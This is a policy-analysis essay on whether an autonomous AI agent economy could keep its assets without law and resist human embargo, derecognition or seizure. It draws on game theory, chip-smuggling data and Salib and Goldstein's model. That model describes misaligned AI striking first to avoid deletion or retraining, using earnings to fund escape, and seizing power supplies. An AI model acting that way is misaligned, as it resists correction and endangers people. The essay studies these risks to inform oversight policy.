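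The obvious response is to put the machines where no police will come. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), by the law professor James Grimmelmann, describes one attempt. Sealand is a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent country. In 2000 a group of entrepreneurs started HavenCo to rent out servers on the platform to customers who wanted to be out of reach of other governments.

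Britain never raided HavenCo. The business attracted few customers, mostly gambling websites, and depended on the shore for fuel, supplies and much of its internet connection. Its founders also fell out with the Bates family. One founder, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002, and the family took over the business. HavenCo had an agreement with Sealand, but only Sealand itself could enforce it.

Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little legal protection from its host. The twelve firms would have the same problem on a platform of their own. The company with the deeds would no longer be a threat, but whoever controlled the platform and the supply boats could take the chips, and the agents would have no court to go to.

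## Is it cheaper to defend assets without law or to win legal recognition?

Agents on a platform like Sealand would have to deter thieves themselves or hope that none came. The argument's tenth premise is that defending assets without law costs agents less than winning legal recognition would. Defence costs almost nothing when people already leave each other's possessions alone, but it gets expensive when somebody strong wants to take them.

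### When intruders back down

Animals often respect possession without any law. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with the *hawk–dove game*, in which two animals meet over something worth 100 to each of them, such as a nest site. A "hawk" fights until one side gets hurt, while a "dove" makes threats but retreats from a real fight. If an injured animal loses 300, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 300, so each averages −100. Two doves average 50 each, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all 100.

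Maynard Smith added a strategy he called "bourgeois", which is to fight for what you already have and retreat from what somebody else has. Suppose all the other animals do this, and each animal is the owner in half of its encounters:

| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Hawk | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Dove | 50 | 0 | 25 |

No animal gains by switching, so owners keep what they have and nobody fights. The speckled wood butterflies behave this way. But the result holds only if the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. If an injury subtracted only 60, hawks would average 60 and the convention would collapse. The opposite rule, that owners give way to intruders, is just as stable in this game. One species of Mexican spider seems to follow it.

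The basic game also assumes that both animals fight equally well. If an intruder wins with probability *p*, attacking an owner who resists is worth 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* is above 75 per cent. The threshold is lower for an intruder with less to lose, falling to about 9 per cent if defeat means a loss of 10 instead of 300.

The twelve firms could probably rely on this convention among themselves, because each depends on the others and could hurt them badly. But if the company that holds the deeds to their site ignored the convention, it would risk little more than a wasted truck trip.

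### Gold claims in California

When a carpenter found gold in California in January 1848, the United States was taking the territory from Mexico. Thousands of miners arrived, and Congress passed no law on their claims until 1866. The economist John Umbeck studied the agreements the miners wrote for themselves. These typically set the size of a claim and required the owner to keep working it. The other miners helped drive off anyone who tried to take it.

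Umbeck argued that a miner would accept such an agreement only if it gave him at least as much as he could take by force. Most miners carried guns, which made them about equally dangerous. They therefore divided the land into claims of roughly equal value, with smaller claims where the ground was richer. Umbeck found little violence among miners who had made these agreements.

The agreements did little for people the miners could overpower. Many camps shut out Chinese or Mexican miners. Native Californians held the land first, but miners drove them off it. Their population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, through killing, disease and hunger.

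Possession without law worked fairly well between rivals of similar strength, but failed where one side was much weaker. AI agents far stronger than people might be able to keep their assets without law, but then people's possessions would be at risk.

### What it costs to fight over 100

The hawk–dove game doesn't let either side prepare for a fight. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas studied models in which people can spend resources on taking things as well as on making them. In a simple version, the twelve firms and a rival both want an asset worth 100. The firms spend *g* on keeping it, the rival spends *h* on getting it, and the firms win with probability *g*/(*g* + *h*). On average the firms end up with

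100*g*/(*g* + *h*) − *g*.

They should keep spending until one more unit improves their chances by an amount worth exactly one unit:

100*h*/(*g* + *h*)² = 1.

The rival's condition is the same with *g* and *h* swapped, so both sides spend the same amount. Setting *h* = *g* gives 100/(4*g*) = 1, so *g* = 25. Each side spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, and is left with 25 on average. Together they spend half the asset's value, and neither has better odds than if both had spent 1.

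If the same effort costs the firms *c* times as much as it costs the rival, the firms' condition becomes 100*h*/(*g* + *h*)² = *c*, while the rival's stays the same. Dividing the firms' condition by the rival's gives *h* = *cg*, so the firms win with probability 1/(1 + *c*), and each side spends 100*c*/(1 + *c*)².

| Firms' cost of effort, compared with the rival's | Firms' chance of winning | Spending by each side | Left for the firms | Left for the rival |
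|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| Equal | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 times | 20% | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 times | 10% | 9 | 1 | 81 |

The police and courts protect a legal owner, who helps pay for them through taxes. If taxes and legal fees take 30 of the 100, the owner keeps 70. To do as well on their own, the firms would have to defend the asset at less than a fifth of the rival's cost. They might manage this with tokens, because splitting a key between countries is much easier than collecting the shares, but probably not with a square kilometre of solar panels.

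Agents can't simply buy legal protection, because the law doesn't treat them as persons. The cost of recognition therefore includes the cost of getting the law changed or of paying a human-owned company to hold title to their assets. In the second case, they must also trust the company.

The model may exaggerate the cost of doing without law. Skaperdas showed in 1992 that two sides without property rights may not arm at all if arming would barely change their odds of winning. Hirshleifer found that the poorer side often puts a larger share of its resources into fighting, because it loses less by cutting production, and so improves its position relative to the richer side.

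However, the model assumes the asset survives the fight. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging two sites in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Six months later, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the outage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions.

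Amazon had legal title and friendly governments, so recognition doesn't protect a data centre from an enemy who wants to destroy it. But Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026 and has sites around the world, while the twelve firms have only one. Physical protection would also add to their costs. The Emirates is considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

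Since fighting is so wasteful, both sides should prefer a deal. If effort costs the firms four times as much as it costs the company with the deeds, a fight leaves the firms with 4 and the company with 64. A deal that gave the firms 25 and the company 75 would be better for both. But the company could sign the deal and then take everything, and the firms couldn't sue.

### How contracts could keep the peace

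The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this inability to make binding deals could lead to disaster. Their Virginia Law Review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), considers AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically, and are partly *misaligned*, meaning they pursue some goals people don't want.

Under current law such a system is somebody's property. If it shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would rather have a replacement that shares 80 per cent, and may delete or retrain it. The police would take the owner's side. A system that foresees this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike even earlier. In the payoff table, the AI's payoff comes first:

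| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so shutting down or retraining the AI counts as one. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have the advantage and that a war between the two sides destroys more than a one-sided attack. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to delete it.

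A right not to be deleted might not help either. Suppose people respect this right but make the AI work for them, and the two sides divide the 5,000 that a one-sided attack would have brought. The AI will obey if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 meets both conditions, but no split would if a one-sided attack brought only 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people give something up by keeping it.

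Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to punish the attacker. But courts could enforce small contracts. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

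The figure of 1,667 is less reassuring than it looks because, in the model, a side that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, only future deals would give it a reason not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed to keep peace. But if each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, all future deals are worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a side would gain more by attacking if it thought trade had more than about a one in five chance of ending each year. With a hundred deals a day, peace would be far easier to keep. So for peace to last, trade has to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

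Contract rights also don't remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, keeping the peace is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, that limit rises to about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would then be giving up something they could have taken by force, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

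### Who would be next?

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes similar rights but doesn't assume that AI systems will want to hire people. Assadi works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He thinks property survives because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, and that anyone who helps rob one group of owners has to worry about being robbed next.

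In episode *48* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They could change the constitution, and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that other owners would stop trusting the system, and would then work and invest less. He points out that Russian industrial output fell by 80 per cent when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations can't explain the whole fall.

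The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could take property only from owners who no longer produce anything useful. Assadi replied that every AI system might one day become obsolete while it still had savings, so it would not want a rule that let others rob unproductive owners. He also asked why people couldn't avoid obsolescence through upgrades if AI systems could. Filan thinks AI systems would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect and change them more easily than brains.

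AI systems might also agree to respect only each other's property. Assadi doubts this, because he expects many kinds of AI to work with people in mixed organisations, where "AIs against humans" would not be an obvious division. But he accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs no others. He also discusses Tasmania, where British colonists took everything from a people who had far simpler technology and shared no legal system with them. From such cases he concludes that AI systems are more likely to rob people if a powerful and clearly separate AI society meets human society suddenly.

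An independent AI economy with its own money, tribunals and property register would be such a separate society. Its agents could rob people without casting doubt on one another's property, and people could seize the agents' assets without making human owners fear for their own. Assadi's argument is therefore a good reason to bring agents into the legal system early, but neither side can rely on it for much protection once agents have built a system of their own.

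### If people have nothing left to sell

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on trade, which could stop being worthwhile once AI systems do every job better than people. Their answer is *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone less skilled if your own time has a better use. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so hiring the accountant saves her $200. An AI system that was short of chips might hire people to look after its servers and use its own computing for something it valued more.

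This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself, since people need energy to live. In that case it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. When Filan raised this in episode 44 of *AXRP* (2025), Salib agreed that wages could fall below what people need to survive, and that explaining a job to a person might cost more than the job is worth. He also accepted that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being profitable, they would probably fight now. Peace therefore depends partly on both sides being unsure when that date will come. AI systems that forecast well might predict it before people do.

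Even if trade continues, it might make AI systems dangerous. A rich system could buy computing power, political influence or weapons until it no longer needed or feared people. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a system able to threaten people would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights delay the conflict. A system with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it. Salib and Goldstein would bar AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, deny them a right to copy themselves, and require records of how they use their computing power.

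Their reply is much weaker if people could have kept the system under control without giving it rights, because its earnings might then pay for its escape. Salib and Goldstein think a system this close to being dangerous could probably get resources anyway, by persuading people to help or copying itself across the internet. They also expect people to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow loss of influence, in which there might never be an event frightening enough to make people act.

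AI systems might also keep trading, but only with each other, as in Cai and colleagues' model. Salib and Goldstein's game can't represent this, because it treats all AI systems as one player. Comparative advantage gives AI systems some reason to keep hiring people, but a cheaper AI supplier could take the work. Assadi has a better answer, since he thinks AI systems would respect people's property even without trading with them. People could then live on income from land and shares, if the AI systems still used the same property system.

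### Making a chip or buying one

Recognition also affects what agents pay for supplies. If the twelve firms lose 9 per cent of their chips a year, they need 900 replacements. Suppose legal recognition would let them order these from a manufacturer for $30,000 each. Without recognition or an unofficial seller, they would have to make their own.

Suppose the firms manage to build a small chip plant for $2 billion, about a tenth of what an advanced one costs today. It lasts ten years, can make up to 100,000 chips a year, and uses $10,000 of materials and energy per chip. The cost of each chip is then

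$10,000 + $200 million ÷ (number of chips made per year).

| Chips in use | Replacements needed per year | Cost of making one | Cost of buying one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | $232,000 | $30,000 |
| 111,000 | 10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 million | 90,000 | $12,200 | $30,000 |

A chip that rents for $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year. If 9 per cent of chips are lost each year, a chip lasts about 11 years on average and earns roughly $195,000 in total. The twelve firms would therefore lose money on every chip they made, even before paying for electricity or allowing for falling rents. They would do better to buy chips from an unofficial seller at six times the normal price.

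An economy with a million chips would be in the opposite position, because making its own chips would cost less than half as much as buying them. Losing the legal right to buy chips would barely affect it. But the twelve firms would have to grow a hundredfold to reach that size, and until they had grown roughly tenfold, it would be cheaper to buy chips from people.

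## Could people stop such an economy by refusing to deal with it?

At their present size, the twelve firms would still want to buy chips from people, and people could refuse to sell. The argument's eleventh premise is that such a refusal would not stop them. Three different acts tend to go by the name of refusal:

- In *derecognition*, people stop treating the firms' money, contracts and property as valid.
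- In an *embargo*, people stop supplying the firms with parts, labour and services.
- In a *seizure*, people take the firms' assets by force.

The effect of each act depends on the firms' material independence. At a low level, the firms need outside technicians and parts, as they do now. At a medium level, they can repair or replace everything except chips, and at a high level they can make chips too.

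| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Derecognition** | The firms lose dollar customers and legal suppliers, but can still trade with each other | Chips cost more, because only unofficial sellers will deal | The firms lose customers |
| **Embargo** | Half the chips gone in about 5 years on average, or all of them after one bad breakdown | Half the chips gone in about 8 years | Almost no effect |
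| **Seizure** | A few truckloads end it | The same | The same, unless the firms have other sites |

These times are based on the failure rates estimated earlier. An embargo works slowly even against firms that rely heavily on outside supplies, as long as they have their own site.

Owning chip plants does nothing to prevent a seizure, which takes a day. The plants help only afterwards, and only if some of them are outside the place where the seizure happened.

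### Rulers need people to obey them

The argument that refusal can defeat any power is old. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, from around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant depends on his subjects to watch and strike for him, so they could bring him down without a fight by no longer serving him. David Hume wrote in 1741 that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, since the governed are always stronger. In 1973 the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this into a practical theory and listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, boycotts and officials refusing to carry out orders.

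The theory describes some events well. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with several thousand soldiers. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay out money on his signature, and a general strike shut down trains and power. Faced with both derecognition and an embargo, Kapp gave up within a week, although he held the government buildings.

Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he needed his own soldiers to accept his rule. A ruler needs the cooperation of the people who do the work and the fighting, who may be a small part of the population. If machines do both, people can achieve little by striking.

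Keeping human workers loyal also costs less when the machines need fewer of them. If an AI supply chain needed 300,000 workers, paying each a million dollars a year would cost $300 billion annually, compared with $3 billion if it needed 3,000.

The theory still applies to the AI workers, because the power firm can't run a market if the other eleven firms stop cooperating. But this protects the agents from one another, and people benefit only if they can influence what the agents are willing to do. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it or train the next version to refuse such work, but it can do neither to an openly available model that runs on the firms' own chips. People might also send in agents that reject the token, since Ashery and colleagues found that a large enough stubborn minority could change a group's convention. The firms could respond by keeping out agents they don't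 know.

Human soldiers differ, so some may desert while others stay. Twelve firms that run copies of one model might all respond to an appeal in the same way, so a strike could be either impossible or complete, and it is hard to predict which.

### One seller is enough

An embargo also needs people outside the economy to act together. Tomašev and colleagues claim that no single actor controls an economy's permeability, and they base this on a 1973 article by the economist Thomas Schelling. The article's best-known example is ice-hockey players who would all have been safer in helmets but went without because the others did.

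Suppose each of fifty countries has a seller who could supply the 900 replacement chips the firms need each year. Ordinary buyers pay $30,000 a chip, and the firms offer $150,000. The seller's country gains an extra 900 × $120,000 = $108 million a year. Suppose too that the firms' survival does each country $1 billion of harm a year.

A country that refuses gives up the $108 million for certain, but prevents the harm only if the other 49 refuse too. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all 49 refuse is above 10.8 per cent. If each decides independently and has a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all do is 61 per cent, and the country should refuse as well. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all do is only 8 per cent, and the country should sell. Either a complete embargo or its collapse can therefore sustain itself, much as a token can be either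 accepted or worthless, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

The number of possible suppliers makes a very large difference:

| Possible suppliers | Chance that all refuse, if each does so with 95% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | 13% |

Real governments influence each other's decisions by signing treaties, watching each other and punishing sellers. A large enough fine would make selling unprofitable whatever other governments did. But as more governments join an embargo, the remaining sellers can charge more, so the temptation to sell is greatest when nearly everyone has joined.

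An embargo with one leak still does some good. At $150,000 each, buying 900 chips a year costs the firms $135 million, and they take in only about $175 million a year if they rent out all 10,000 chips at $2 an hour. They would survive, but with little money left to build a chip plant.

### China bans Bitcoin mining

In September 2019, China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining, the computing work that secures the ledger and earns new bitcoins. Its government banned mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network's total computing power fell by 38 per cent that month. Declared mining in mainland China dropped to almost nothing.

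The Bitcoin network recovered from China's 2021 mining ban in about six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network's computing rate fell to a low of 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second on 27 June. By 21 December the rate was 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

Much of the computing power reappeared abroad. The American share of the total rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 35 per cent in August and 38 per cent the following January. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8 to 18 per cent, then fell to 13 after power cuts, an internet shutdown, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners. A country that welcomes displaced miners may not do so for long.

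Some of the mining seems never to have left China. The country's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22 per cent in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks nobody could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. Many miners had probably carried on and disguised their location by routing connections through other countries. This would also explain why Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizeable shares when the researchers knew of no significant mining in either.

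This is good evidence that one country can't stop an activity that needs only machines, cheap power and a country willing to host it, even when much of the industry was within its borders. It is weaker evidence about the twelve firms. The miners were people who owned their machines and could ship them abroad, whereas the firms' agents would need the human-owned company's permission to move a single rack. Other governments also didn't join the ban, and China could lose the industry without much harm because little else in its economy relied on it.

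### Banned chips in China

American controls on AI chips are a closer test, because they restrict what the firms would need to buy. Since 2022 the United States has limited which chips companies can sell to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had still brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

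Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press reports of diverted shipments, then adds an allowance for those that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, agree reasonably well, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. The first estimate assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the diverted computing power. If a seller had a one in four chance of being caught, the fine in the fifty-country example would have to exceed $432 million to cancel a gain of $108 million.

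Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At double the normal price, the twelve firms would pay $54 million a year for their 900 replacement chips, far less than in the example. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 300 times that many chips in 2025.

A single intermediary can matter a great deal. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them, though the company later said it had located substantially all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

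Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but its refusal made little difference. Other Nvidia customers kept supplying Megaspeed, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

A country's refusal to deal can be evaded, as a company's can. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces chips that reached China through university purchases.

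Chinese companies could also generally rent the chips legally in third countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Agents with money could also rent chips, so they would not have to defend a site.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't stay under it by splitting the work between linked sites. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

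It is too early to tell whether the rule works. Two weeks after it took effect, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

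The United States has not been consistent either. In January 2026, it went from presuming it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China to deciding each case individually, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An embargo on an AI economy would have to survive many such policy changes in many countries.

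However, the buyers in China have the support of a powerful state, and Epoch AI notes that reselling the chips is legal there. An AI economy that every government opposed would have no such market to buy from. So the chip controls show that when only some countries refuse to sell, many of the goods still reach a country that wants them, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if every country refused.

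### A machine that only one company makes

Refusal is more likely to work where there are few suppliers, as with ASML's lithography machines. A smuggler can hide a chip in a suitcase, but ASML's most advanced machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need the company's own engineers to install them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. A bill before Congress would extend the ban to all of ASML's immersion machines, an older type that China can still buy. McGuire expects the bill to pass by the end of the year.

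There is some evidence that such limits hurt. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged that China's own chips were not enough in 2025 to train models at the largest scale, partly because many were defective and partly because they were split among different developers. China kept building AI anyway, but it had government money and a large domestic chip industry. Twelve firms with neither would find it much harder to get around the same refusal.

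A refusal to sell lithography machines could probably keep a small AI economy from growing, but it is unlikely to end one quickly. Without new chips, the firms would still have about 1,650 of their 10,000 after twenty years. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody sold them a machine or helped them design a substitute, the refusal would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long.

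### Who can afford to refuse?

People may also find it hard to refuse if they come to need what the AI economy sells. The European Union got about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil within a year, but it was still buying some Russian gas three years later. Even governments that wanted to stop, and agreed on why, kept buying because homes and factories needed the fuel.

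Dependence on AI services could be worse, because the harm might come sooner. If the twelve firms ran scheduling for a country's hospitals, the hospitals might struggle within a day if dealings stopped, while the firms could go for years without new chips. The firms would lose income too, so each side could put some pressure on the other. But as in a strike, the side that can wait longer has the advantage. The automated firms in Critch's story were hard to shut down for the same reason.

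Tomašev and colleagues argue that how well a barrier works depends on how much of all economic activity passes through the agents' markets. Suppose refusing to deal with the agents' firms would cost a country $100 million this year, and the cost doubles annually as hospitals, banks and power companies sign up, while the harm from the firms' survival stays at $1 billion a year. If other countries join in, refusing costs less than the harm for the first four years, but in the fifth it costs $1.6 billion. The best time to refuse would therefore be while the firms were still small and useful, when few people would see any reason to.
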